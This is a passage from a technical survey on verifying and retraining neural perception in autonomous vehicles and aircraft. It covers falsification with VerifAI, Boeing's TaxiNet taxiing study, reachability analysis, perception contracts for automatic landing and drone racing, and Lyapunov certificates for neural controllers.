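Retraining on counterexamples helped far more than cropping and flipping images, and a third as many images worked about as well when the error table was used to select them. Counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling led to poor recall, probably because they resembled one another. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the Halton sequence's good results to the variety of the examples it produced.

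Two features of the design may exaggerate the advantage of training on counterexamples. The original network got every test image wrong, so its low score partly results from how the images were selected, and another network with different weights would get some of them right by luck. More importantly, the counterexamples are new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only alters old ones. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on 750 new scenes chosen without regard to whether the original network failed on them, so it can't separate the value of failures from the value of more varied data.

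In a further experiment, they repeated the cycle of finding counterexamples and retraining. Generating the counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of confidence in the network. Accuracy on the original test images rose slightly. Adding more counterexamples did not always help. In the third round, a network whose added counterexamples amounted to 17% of the training set had higher precision on all three sets of test failures than one with 50%.

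The training and test images all came from the same generator, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about photographs of real roads, which Dreossi and colleagues left to later work.

### Harmless and harmful misdetections

A test of the detector alone gives a missed car the same weight whether it is directly ahead or too far away to matter. Many such errors never endanger the vehicle, and images that correct them take up room in the training set. Compositional falsification, which Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had introduced the year before, offers a way to tell the errors apart. It starts from the region of uncertainty described earlier, the starting speeds and distances that are safe with an always-right classifier but not with an always-wrong one. Finding this region needs no images. Two steps follow:

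1. Generate images only for that region and look for ones that the real network misclassifies.
2. Run the complete closed loop with those images to see which errors lead to a violation.

The first step needs no vehicle simulation. Only the second runs everything together, on a short list of suspects.

They applied this to a simulated car approaching a stationary one at up to 40 mph. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and AlexNet to detect the stationary car, and a detection puts it into a warning mode. The specification is that the cars must not collide, so the robustness value is the smallest distance between them, which becomes negative when the simulated car continues past the point of impact.

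| Start | Position of the car in the image | AlexNet | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mph, 45 m | middle of the road | misses it | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | right-hand side | detects it | 9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | middle of the road | misses it | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | left-hand side | detects it | 12.41 |

The misdetections cause these crashes, because the same starting conditions are safe when the network detects the other car. Other misdetections did not lead to a collision when the car started at 28 mph from 50 metres away, or at 24 mph from 35 metres away. The isolated mistake found in Inception-v3 did not affect safety because it corresponded to a distance of 4.88 metres, where the system uses radar.

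The share of perception errors that cause harm depends on the rest of the vehicle. In a second simulation, a car relied only on its camera to brake for cows. The network had 95% accuracy on its validation images, but most of the misclassified images tested in the simulator led to a collision.

Comparing only the two extremes assumes that an always-wrong classifier is the worst case. That assumption is reasonable when an error can only delay braking. In the traffic-cone experiment of the previous section, braking too early was also dangerous, so a detector that is sometimes wrong might do more harm than one that never detects the cones.

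Dreossi and colleagues did not use this filter when they retrained squeezeDet, and they named training on system-level counterexamples as future work. Such training requires a tool that runs the whole closed loop and handles the training data.

### VerifAI as a design tool

VerifAI, the toolkit that provided the guided searches in the previous section, combines these functions. The user supplies a simulator with the system's own code, a property to check, and a description of the possible scenes. The toolkit works with different simulators. The scene description can be a program in Scenic, a language that can specify, for instance, that a car stands somewhere along the centre of a lane, with random variation.

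Dreossi and colleagues also used the search for design by changing what counts as a failure. In one experiment, they reversed the sign of the score for a simulated car that has to climb a steep hill, so that a "counterexample" was a choice of training algorithm and training-set size that produced a successful controller. In another, they took a real accident from 2017, in which a turning car hit an autonomous one, and varied the starting positions to find out how much advance warning would have prevented it.

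### The Boeing taxiing system

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI to take an industrial prototype through one full cycle of testing, diagnosis and retraining. Boeing developed the prototype, TaxiNet, for a US defence research programme. A camera on the right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the network as having 24 layers, five of them convolutional.

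Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues also wanted to test starts up to 8 metres away, so for most experiments they used a weaker specification,

F[0,10] G (c ≤ 1.5)

where c is the distance from the centreline in metres and F means "at some time in the interval". Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and it must stay there until the end of the 30-second run.

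They varied six parameters: the two coordinates of the starting position, the heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start anywhere along 2 kilometres of runway, pointing up to 30 degrees off the runway's direction, at any time from 6 am to 6 pm. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the images and computed the motion. At first they also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but they dropped it because its effect was negligible.

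Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images were in the training set, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps. The team learned the training parameters only after drawing its conclusions. It then trained its own copy of the network and repeated the experiments, which produced the published figures.

Random sampling was enough to find failures in the taxiing system. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the specification only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

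### Finding the causes

To sort the many failures, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter in turn. The aircraft did well in the late morning and consistently badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. Along the runway, performance was steady except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off. The airport map shows another runway crossing this one at about 1,450 metres, and in the simulator's images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

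The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the system did much worse under dark clouds than in clear weather, but at 2 pm the opposite was true. Brightness could not explain this, because the system did very well at noon. Comparing images, the team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that it is much fainter under clouds. They then fixed the starting position and the weather, varied only the time of day, and ran the tests with X-Plane's shadow rendering on and off. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in an error table, because the two series of runs differed only in the suspected cause.

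They then repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run met the specification, so the network's errors were responsible for all the failures. This test applies the idea of the always-right classifier to individual runs. Changing the controller might also help, as it did in the previous section, where the first lane-keeping controller was also safe with exact estimates and Ghosh and colleagues made the system safer by changing the controller's gains.

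### Retraining and the remaining failures

Fremont and colleagues retrained the first networks without using the failures. They replaced the original training set with a new one of the same size, sampled either at random or with a Halton sequence from the scene description they had used for testing. For a third network, they took more images from the problem areas. The stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 metres, which contains the crossing, supplied half of the images instead of a fifth, and the first 400 metres supplied 35%.

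In an appendix, they instead enlarged the randomly trained network's training and validation sets by 20% and trained it for 20 more rounds. The extra images came from random scenes, from the crossing, or from a distribution of failures that VerifAI had learned.

| Training images | Meets the specification | Leaves the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random | 82% | 3.9% |
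| New set, Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, weighted towards trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random set plus 20% more random images | 85% | not given |
| Random set plus 20% from learned failures | 82% | not given |
| Random set plus 20% from the crossing | 73% | not given |

Covering the range of conditions evenly produced most of the improvement and was enough to remove the dependence on time of day and clouds, including the problems with shadows. The weighted set improved on the Halton set by a further three percentage points.

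The last three rows make the comparison missing from the car experiment, and counterexamples did worse than random scenes. With the same number of additional images, random scenes helped, learned failures made no difference, and images of the crossing made the network clearly worse. Fremont and colleagues give one figure per training set, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training, but the fall from 82% to 73% is less likely to be.

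The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. The car detector's gains were largest on images chosen because an earlier network had failed on them. The taxiing figures cover the whole range of operation, so a gain at the crossing does little to improve them if accuracy drops elsewhere. Training on images of the crossing may also be less effective, because an image that shows neither the centreline nor the edges may not contain enough information to determine the aircraft's position, even if it is labelled correctly.

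The network trained on the weighted set performed much better near the crossing, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. The network did worse along the rest of the runway than the networks trained on evenly spread images. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. They suggest more rounds of the loop, more data and a larger network.

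The counterexamples were still useful for diagnosis because they revealed the shadow and the crossing, neither of which was a parameter in the scene description.

### Mapping the unsafe states

Later work on TaxiNet replaced sampled runs with a map of all unsafe starting states. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a given time. They define a value for each starting state x,

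V(x) = min l(x(τ)) over all times τ up to the horizon

where x(τ) is the aircraft's state at time τ and l is its distance to the edge of the runway, negative once it has gone over. V(x) is thus the robustness value of the run that starts at x, and the tube contains every state where it is zero or less.

Simulating a run from each of about a million grid points would have taken an estimated 67 days, mainly because every run needs many new images. But at a given time of day, the image depends only on the aircraft's state. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore rendered one image per grid point, recorded the resulting steering command, and computed V backwards in time from those commands and the known dynamics. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. The result is approximate because the network's behaviour between grid points is unknown.

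The researchers traced one bulge in the map to a marking at the side of the runway. In the morning, the network mistook the marking for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When they covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied correctly. It also taxied correctly at night, when the marking was too dark to see, but from other starting points it did worse at night because the centreline was invisible too. They also found more unsafe states to the right of the centreline than to the left, and attributed this to the camera's position on the right wing. This suggests moving the camera or adding another, rather than just retraining the network.

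A random search took 145 simulations on average to find one failure caused by the marking. At about 6 seconds each, that is roughly 15 minutes, so the method is more useful for showing how far each kind of failure extends than for finding a first failure.

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, used such maps to retrain TaxiNet. They trained a second neural network to approximate V across three times of day and two cloud conditions. They then added images from the unsafe regions of one runway to TaxiNet's public training set, labeled with the true positions, and continued training TaxiNet. The volume of the unsafe set shrank by 20%. On a different runway, the average estimation error over 125 random runs fell by 10%, though some previously safe starting states became unsafe. To limit such losses, they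 had to balance safe and unsafe images carefully. They report no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen images, so the question that Fremont and colleagues' appendix raised remains open for this method.

They also tested estimation error as a predictor of danger and found it unreliable. The controller recovered from some states with large errors, while some states with small errors led the aircraft off the runway. Changing the error threshold did not help. Compositional falsification had indicated the same for braking, and this result confirms it for steering. Searching for the worst estimates can therefore miss the images on which the network most needs correction.

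An alternative to retraining leaves TaxiNet unchanged and adds a classifier trained to recognise images from unsafe states. Each time the classifier raises an alarm, the aircraft slows a little, if necessary to a stop. This reduced the unsafe share of the state space from 25.75% to 14.83%, but the classifier also raises false alarms. On one runway absent from the training data, it was right only about 70% of the time when tuned to miss very few dangerous images.

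### Separate error rates for each condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's error rates to calculate the probability that an aircraft leaves the centreline on a journey through changing light. None of the studies above gives this probability. On the 2025 paper's data, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single average would not describe either condition accurately, so Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each.

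The model divides the aircraft's positions and headings into a finite number of states. For each state s and condition e, it uses a set of images taken in that state, and counts how often the network returns each estimate y. The probability of y is

α(y) = C(s, y) / (total number of images for s under e)

where C(s, y) is that count. The controller and the dynamics determine which state follows from each estimate, so these probabilities yield a matrix P of transitions from state to state. Taking the H-th power of P gives the probabilities after H steps, including the probability of having reached an error state at any point along the way.

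Watson and colleagues call a condition with a fixed duration a scenario, and chain scenarios together. In the simplest case, suppose the risk of an error is 2% on a bright stretch and 10% on a dark one, wherever the aircraft starts. The risk over both is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%. In the full model, the risk depends on the state in which the aircraft leaves the first stretch, so matrices replace the single numbers. The calculation can also be run backwards to find the range of starting conditions that keeps the risk within a permitted limit. Further rules bound the risk when the order of the conditions is not known in advance.

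Such figures help a designer decide whether to collect more dark images or limit how long the aircraft may taxi in the dark. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* instead assumes the worst case for the same system, in which the network's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. This approach needs no images, but it doesn't account for anything the network does well.

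The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the images used to estimate them. The matrix calculation also assumes that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next, but real errors can persist. A shadow that distorts one estimate will still be in the picture a moment later, and several errors in the same direction can carry an aircraft off the centreline, whereas independent errors would largely cancel out.

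## Perception contracts for automatic landing and drone racing

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep the network and controller fixed and search for the environment conditions under which the closed loop is provably safe, whereas retraining or retuning keeps the range of conditions that the engineers first set. They apply this method first to an aircraft that lands by camera and then to a drone that flies through a series of gates. The method uses a perception contract, which bounds the network's estimates much as Ghosh and colleagues' surrogate did, but comes with a measurement of how often real estimates fall within the bound.

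### Conformance and correctness

A perception contract M gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates. Given a set of starting states, a range of environment conditions and a safe region, it must meet two requirements:

- **Conformance:** for every state x that the system may enter and every e in the range, the real estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** every run stays in the safe region even if, at each step, the controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

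Conformance and correctness together imply that the real system is safe. Let R(t) be the reachable set at time t, computed with M in place of the perception map. A real run starts in R(0). If its state x at time t lies in R(t), then by conformance the real estimate lies in M(x), so the next state lies in R(t+1). The whole run therefore stays within the reachable sets, which lie in the safe region by correctness.

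Conformance has to hold on the states that the system may enter, which are unknown before the analysis, so the argument looks circular. Li and colleagues point out that a very crude outer bound on those states is enough to start with, and that the contract can then prove a much stronger requirement.

Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder. In the braking example from the first section, no threshold is correct under a contract wide enough for perception to conform in both glare and rain, and perception does not conform to a narrower contract. The engineers can meet both requirements only by dropping the safety claim for one of these conditions. Luca Carlone, a roboticist quoted in Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the aim as perception that is good enough not to put safety at risk, rather than perfect.

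A verifier can prove correctness, but engineers can only test conformance on samples, because the real perception map has no usable formula.

### Learning contracts for lane keeping

The idea began with lane keeping. In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts for a simulated electric car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a neural network that detects lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid. In each cell, they used linear regression to model the average estimate as a function of the true values, and made this the centre of M(x). An optimiser then found the estimate nearest to that centre that would make the controller steer badly, and they set the radius of M(x) just short of it. The contract is therefore correct by construction, and only its conformance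 needs measuring. With the finest grid, which had 160 cells, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells.

Conformance was lowest when the car was in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, which is where it was safest. Hsieh and colleagues required that the combined error in position and heading never increase, and a car with almost no error can meet this requirement only if its estimates are almost exact. When they required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores around the lane centre disappeared. Conformance also rose when they tested only on two-lane roads instead of a mixture of road types, because the estimates varied less.

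In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used a CEGIS loop to learn the contract itself. They started with 24,144 samples across 40 regions, each pairing a true position and heading with LaneNet's estimate of them. For each region, a learner builds a decision tree that accepts all the harmless pairs. A solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but would make the controller violate the requirement. If it finds one, the learner takes that pair as a negative example and builds a new tree. LaneNet may never produce the pairs found this way.

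In 30 of the 40 regions, all the training estimates were harmless under a relaxed requirement like the one above. When the trees used only the errors in distance and heading, the loop found a contract for all 30, in about six rounds on average and 24 at most. Sometimes the solver returned only false counterexamples caused by rounding, and Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract, though they concede that this is not a proof.

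Decision trees can describe irregular sets of estimates, while Hsieh and colleagues' contracts use balls. The difference mattered most in the other ten regions, where some estimates were harmful and the trees classified 96% of test pairs correctly on average, compared with 57% for the balls. The trees took longer to compute, at about 94 seconds per region instead of 5.

### Fitting a contract to samples

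Li and colleagues' algorithm, DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts), adjusts the conditions, which both lane-keeping studies fixed in advance. The user supplies a set of starting states, a range of conditions, a safe region and one nominal condition, such as clear daylight, in which the system is known to work from at least one starting state. DaRePC then fits a contract in four steps.

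1. Draw n random combinations of state and condition, and record the perception map's estimate for each.
2. Fit a regression function from the true state to the estimate. This is the centre of M(x).
3. Compute how far each recorded estimate lies from the centre.
4. Fit a second function, the radius of M(x), so that a chosen share q of these distances falls within it.

The last step uses quantile regression. Ordinary regression would fit the average distance, leaving many estimates outside the radius. Quantile regression minimizes a loss that adds q for each unit by which the radius falls short of a point's distance and 1 − q for each unit by which it exceeds that distance. If q = 0.91 and the radius is a constant, increasing the radius slightly raises the loss by 0.09 per unit for every point inside and lowers it by 0.91 per unit for every point outside. These changes cancel when 91% of the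 points are inside, so the loss is smallest there.

The share of samples inside the contract is only an estimate of the true conformance, meaning the probability that a new random sample would fall inside. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two. For n independent samples, the probability that the measured share exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most

exp(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to a permitted risk δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(1/δ), so the number of samples needed is

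n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the landing system, Li and colleagues wanted a true conformance of 90%, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. This requires n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) = 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. They rounded this up to 40,000 and set q to 91%, the target plus ε. Reducing δ to 0.01% would add only about 11,500 samples, but halving ε would quadruple n. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables.

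The inequality assumes a contract chosen before sampling. DaRePC uses the same samples to fit the contract and to measure it, and a fitted function usually matches its own data better than new data. The difference may be small with 40,000 samples, but the inequality does not account for it. Measuring the finished contract on a second, independent set of samples would fix this.

### Refining the conditions

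Given a contract, DaRePC over-approximates the reachable sets from the whole set of starting states. There are three possible outcomes.

- If the reachable sets stay inside the safe region at all times, the algorithm accepts these starting states.
- If the reachable set lies partly outside the safe region at some time, the algorithm splits the starting states into two smaller sets, narrows the range of conditions around the nominal one, fits a new contract and checks both sets.
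- If the reachable set lies wholly outside the safe region at some time, the algorithm stops and returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

If the reachable set only partly leaves the safe region, this may be a false alarm caused by a loose contract or over-approximation. Smaller starting sets and narrower conditions each tighten the computation, so in most cases repeating the step eventually shows whether the failure is real. If the entire set is outside the safe region and the contract conforms, every real run must also be outside it at that time. The range of conditions always includes the nominal one, so narrowing the range cannot hide a failure that occurs there.

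Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates under several assumptions. The contract must conform, and both it and the reachable sets must converge to the system's actual behaviour as the sets of conditions and starting states shrink. The system must also satisfy or violate the requirement with some margin, because a run that only touches the boundary could make the algorithm keep splitting forever. They checked the assumption about the contract on the landing system. After three and six refinements, the new contracts lay inside the earlier ones and still contained the nominal estimates.

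DaRePC uses the reachability check to decide when to narrow the range of conditions, and it removes those in which the estimates are far from the true states. Large errors can be harmless, as the taxiing experiments showed, so DaRePC may remove conditions in which the aircraft would have landed safely.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

The first case study is a prototype that lands an aircraft at airports without an expensive radio guidance system. The approach begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. The aircraft's state consists of its three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. A neural network finds known runway points in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses their positions there to estimate every state variable except speed. Li and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the images but used the system's actual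 perception code.

The safe region is a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. An aircraft that leaves them must abort the landing. The conditions are the ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The nominal condition is a brightness of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0.

For a starting set 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, DaRePC found a safe range of conditions after 12 refinements. The final contract contained 92.4% of the samples. Li and colleagues then simulated 30 landings from random starting states under random accepted conditions, and all 30 stayed in the safe region. They also simulated 10 landings under rejected conditions, and 8 left the safe region.

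The algorithm rejected most conditions with a brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also rejected conditions near the nominal brightness, from 0.95 to 1.1, when the sun angle was 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, the system worked with a brightness of only 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the weak ambient light. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could not describe this pattern, and an engineer who tested each factor with the other at its nominal value would miss both exceptions.

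A second starting set was 30 metres long and 40 metres high, so some approaches began up to 20 metres too high or too low. After splitting the starting states five times and narrowing the conditions eight times, the algorithm returned a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from the states and conditions in that counterexample left the safe region. Repeating the landings with exact estimates, as Fremont and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, would show whether the camera or the starting position caused the failures.

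### Flying a drone through gates

The racing drone has 12 state variables: its position, velocity, three orientation angles, and the rates of change of those angles. Its safe region is a tube through the gates. Li and colleagues built a simulator from neural radiance fields, which are models trained on photographs of a three-dimensional scene that can render it from any viewpoint. The conditions are fog density and darkness, and the nominal condition is clear and bright.

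The drone estimates its position and yaw with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the drone's position, moves them according to the dynamics, and keeps those that fit the latest image. The estimate therefore also depends on earlier images, whereas in the theory, an estimate depends only on the current state and conditions. To address this, Li and colleagues sampled along the planned path so that the filter's history would resemble that of a real flight.

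They considered this perception system too sensitive for a target of 90%, so they used 70%, with ε = 2% and δ = 1%. With these values, the formula gives a sample size of about 5,760. DaRePC needed 23 refinements from a starting set only 2 centimetres wide in each direction. The conditions it accepted formed a roughly round region around clear, bright weather.

| | Landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
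| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance in the test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs under accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs under rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

In both cases, conformance was higher in the test runs than on the samples. For the landing system, Li and colleagues attribute this to the different distribution of states, since an aircraft on a real approach stays mostly near the planned path.

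### The safety theorem and the test runs

Of the 30,000 observations from the 30 safe landings, 410 fell outside the contract, an average of about 14 per run. The safety theorem requires every observation in a run to conform, because its induction fails at the first one that doesn't, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these landings. One of the 30 left the computed reachable sets but stayed in the safe region, though the theorem did not guarantee that it would.

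High average conformance helps little here because each run is long. If non-conforming observations occurred independently at the measured rate of 1.4%, only about one run in a million would have none among its 1,000 observations, and conformance would have to be 99.93% for half of the runs to have none. Real errors tend to cluster, so some of the 30 landings may have conformed throughout while others had long stretches of bad estimates. The total of 410 non-conforming observations does not show how they were distributed across the landings.

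Two things could plausibly explain why the landings were still safe. The reachable sets allow for the worst permitted estimate at every step, so the aircraft can stay within them despite an occasional estimate outside the contract if the surrounding estimates are better than the worst case. A single bad estimate also affects only one command, and the next can correct it. But these points are not part of the theorem, and they would not help an aircraft that received bad estimates for several seconds.

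All 30 test landings under the accepted conditions were safe, so we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such landings would fail. For the drone's 20 flights, the corresponding limit is about 14%. These limits are far too high to certify an aircraft. Most runs under the rejected conditions failed, and this contrast is better evidence that DaRePC drew the boundary between accepted and rejected conditions in roughly the right place.

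The conformance figure is also an average over the sampled states and conditions. A contract with 90% conformance overall may have much lower conformance in one part of the range, and an aircraft that flies there will receive repeated non-conforming estimates. Hsieh and colleagues warn against interpreting the figure as the probability that the system is safe, since states and conditions may occur with different frequencies in use than in the sample. Li and colleagues also list changes in the distribution of states and conditions as a limitation.

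### Success through narrower claims

DaRePC can succeed without improving the vehicle, because whenever a proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions that the proof must cover. If the system works in the nominal condition, DaRePC can keep narrowing the range until a proof succeeds. A result of "safe" therefore means little unless the size of the accepted range is also given. The drone's range covered only weather close to the ideal.

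A narrow claim can still be useful if the vehicle's operators can tell when it applies. They can compute the sun's angle from the date, time and runway direction, and measure the ambient light. An airport could then permit camera landings only at suitable times. Fog that varies along the flight path would be harder to handle, partly because the analysis assumes conditions stay constant throughout a run. The network's developers can also use the rejected conditions to decide where to look for improvements. Images with glare at normal brightness would be an obvious addition to the landing system's training set, although the taxiing experiments raised doubts about such additions.

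*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim but replaces the safe region with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must decrease along every run so that the system settles at its target. The experiments again involve automatic landing, with images from Google Earth as well as rendered ones.

### Contracts in reverse

A contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a vehicle in operation has only the estimate. Astorga and colleagues therefore propose checking contracts during operation only at test sites with extra sensors that measure the true position. Two later methods instead bound the possible true states for a given estimate, so the vehicle can use the bounds itself.

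*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tests a learned contract on a real quadcopter that uses its camera to find a landing pad. A small neural network takes the drone's state and its estimate of the pad's position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position and also penalises large ones, because a large enough ellipsoid would always contain it. If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, the drone lands. Otherwise it flies closer and measures again. The drone landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that relied on its first estimate failed in 9 of 10.

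Their bound on the error rate accounts for fitting and measuring on the same data, which DaRePC's does not. It adds a term of the form

(12L/α) √(p/N)

where p is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of samples, L measures how strongly the output depends on the parameters, and α is a setting used in training. The connections between the network's two hidden layers alone account for 8,192 parameters, and there were 5,000 samples. The term is therefore more than 15 times L/α, and unless that ratio is very small, the bound exceeds 100% and says nothing.

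The measured error rate was much lower, at 0.19%, but it held only for the camera settings used in training. Sun and colleagues kept the same camera, room and landing pad but increased the camera's image buffer from one frame to five, which delayed the images. The true position then fell outside the ellipsoid in 11.05% of measurements.

### Acting on the riskiest state

The cruise-control correction that Miao and colleagues developed also reverses a contract. For an estimate y, it uses the set of true states that could have produced y, called the preimage of the contract:

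M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the perception map conforms to M, the preimage always contains the actual state. The correction gives the controller the exact measurements of the riskiest state in this set. For instance, if a lead car might be 12 to 20 metres ahead, the controller acts as though it were 12 metres away.

They prove that the corrected system is safe, assuming that the perception map conforms, that the controller is safe with exact measurements, and that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last assumption suits a car that only has to avoid the vehicle ahead, but it fails when there is danger on both sides. In the braking example, with errors from −2 to 3 metres, an estimate of 14 metres means the true distance is between 11 and 16. Acting on 11 prevents a collision, but if the true distance is 16, the car brakes too early and violates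 the specification.

Steering has the same difficulty. Miao and colleagues give distance from the lane centre as an example of a risk measure. By that measure, cars at the left and right edges are equally at risk, so every command that is safe for one would have to be safe for the other. But a sharp right turn is safe only for the car on the left.

Tests of the correction in the CARLA driving simulator covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with exact measurements, but only the 9 in clear weather were safe with the real perception system. A Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of states and estimates. Running the network repeatedly on the same estimate yields a range of possible states.

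The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than with exact measurements, so the car was not simply crawling along or stopping. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the true state falling outside the learned preimage at some point, which they saw in the logs. On test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

That explanation is probably incomplete, because the results differed between three controllers that shared the same learned preimage. Of the 15 unsafe scenarios each controller faced, the correction recovered all 15 with a simple geometric steering rule, 12 with the Stanley controller that the lane-keeping studies also used, and only 6 with pure pursuit, which steers towards a point some distance ahead. Some controllers may have led the car into states where the preimage was less accurate, or some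 may have tolerated the same misses better than others. Checking the logs of the 33 successful runs for misses would help to distinguish these possibilities.

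## A neural controller and state estimator with a stability proof

Simpler sensors, unlike the cameras in the landing and racing systems, have a known formula for their reading in each state, so a loop can learn the controller, the state estimator and the proof together. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) does this for a pendulum and a simulated drone. The loop searches for states where the proof fails, and a successful final verification covers every starting state in a stated region.

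### A function that falls at every step

The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases with every step of the closed loop. Abate compares it to stored energy, because a system that keeps losing energy must settle where the energy is lowest. Engineers usually build these functions by hand from the physics of the system. Abate calls any such function a certificate, because finding one is enough to prove the requirement.

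Yang and colleagues write the decrease condition as

V(s⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s)

where s is the current state, s⁺ is the state one step later, and κ is a small positive constant. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value per step, so after 50 steps at most 0.5% of it remains.

The condition concerns a single step, so a counterexample is a single state at which V does not fall far enough, and it can be found without simulating a whole run. If the condition holds throughout a set that the system cannot leave, every run that starts there converges to the target. V then certifies that set as part of the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which runs converge.

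A controller that acts on an estimate x̂ complicates this, because the next state depends on the estimation error as well as on the true state x. The proof therefore has to follow the pair s = (x, e), with e = x̂ − x. (In this section, e means the estimation error, not the environment conditions.)

### A certificate for a one-variable system

Consider a system x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which drifts away from zero by 20% per step if nobody controls it. The controller applies u = −0.5x̂, and the estimator halves its error at each step, so e⁺ = 0.5e. Substituting x̂ = x + e gives x⁺ = 0.7x − 0.5e. As a candidate certificate, take

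V = x² + c·e²

where c is the one number to be learned. To keep the arithmetic short, the example asks only that V fall, however slightly.

| Candidate | State (x, e) | V before | V after | To pass here, c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | (1, −1) | 1.5 | 1.565 | 0.587 |
| c = 0.6 | (0.7, −1) | 1.09 | 1.130 | 0.653 |
| c = 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 1.69 | 0.587 |

The first two rows are counterexamples. At (1, −1), the estimator outputs zero when the true state is 1, so the controller applies no control and x grows to 1.2. The estimation error shrinks, but with c = 0.5 it has too little weight in V for its decrease to offset the growth in x.

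Algebra settles the matter for all states. In one step, V falls by

0.51x² + 0.7xe + (0.75c − 0.25)e²

which is positive for every state except the target if 0.51 × (0.75c − 0.25) is greater than 0.35². That means c must be above about 0.654, so the second counterexample came very close to the exact limit.

The controller and the estimator were sound. From (1, −1), x goes to 1.2, 1.09, 0.89 and on towards zero for any value of c. The counterexamples refuted only the proposed proof, unlike a failed simulator run, which shows that the design itself is faulty. A loop that trains all three parts together can respond to a violation by changing any of them.

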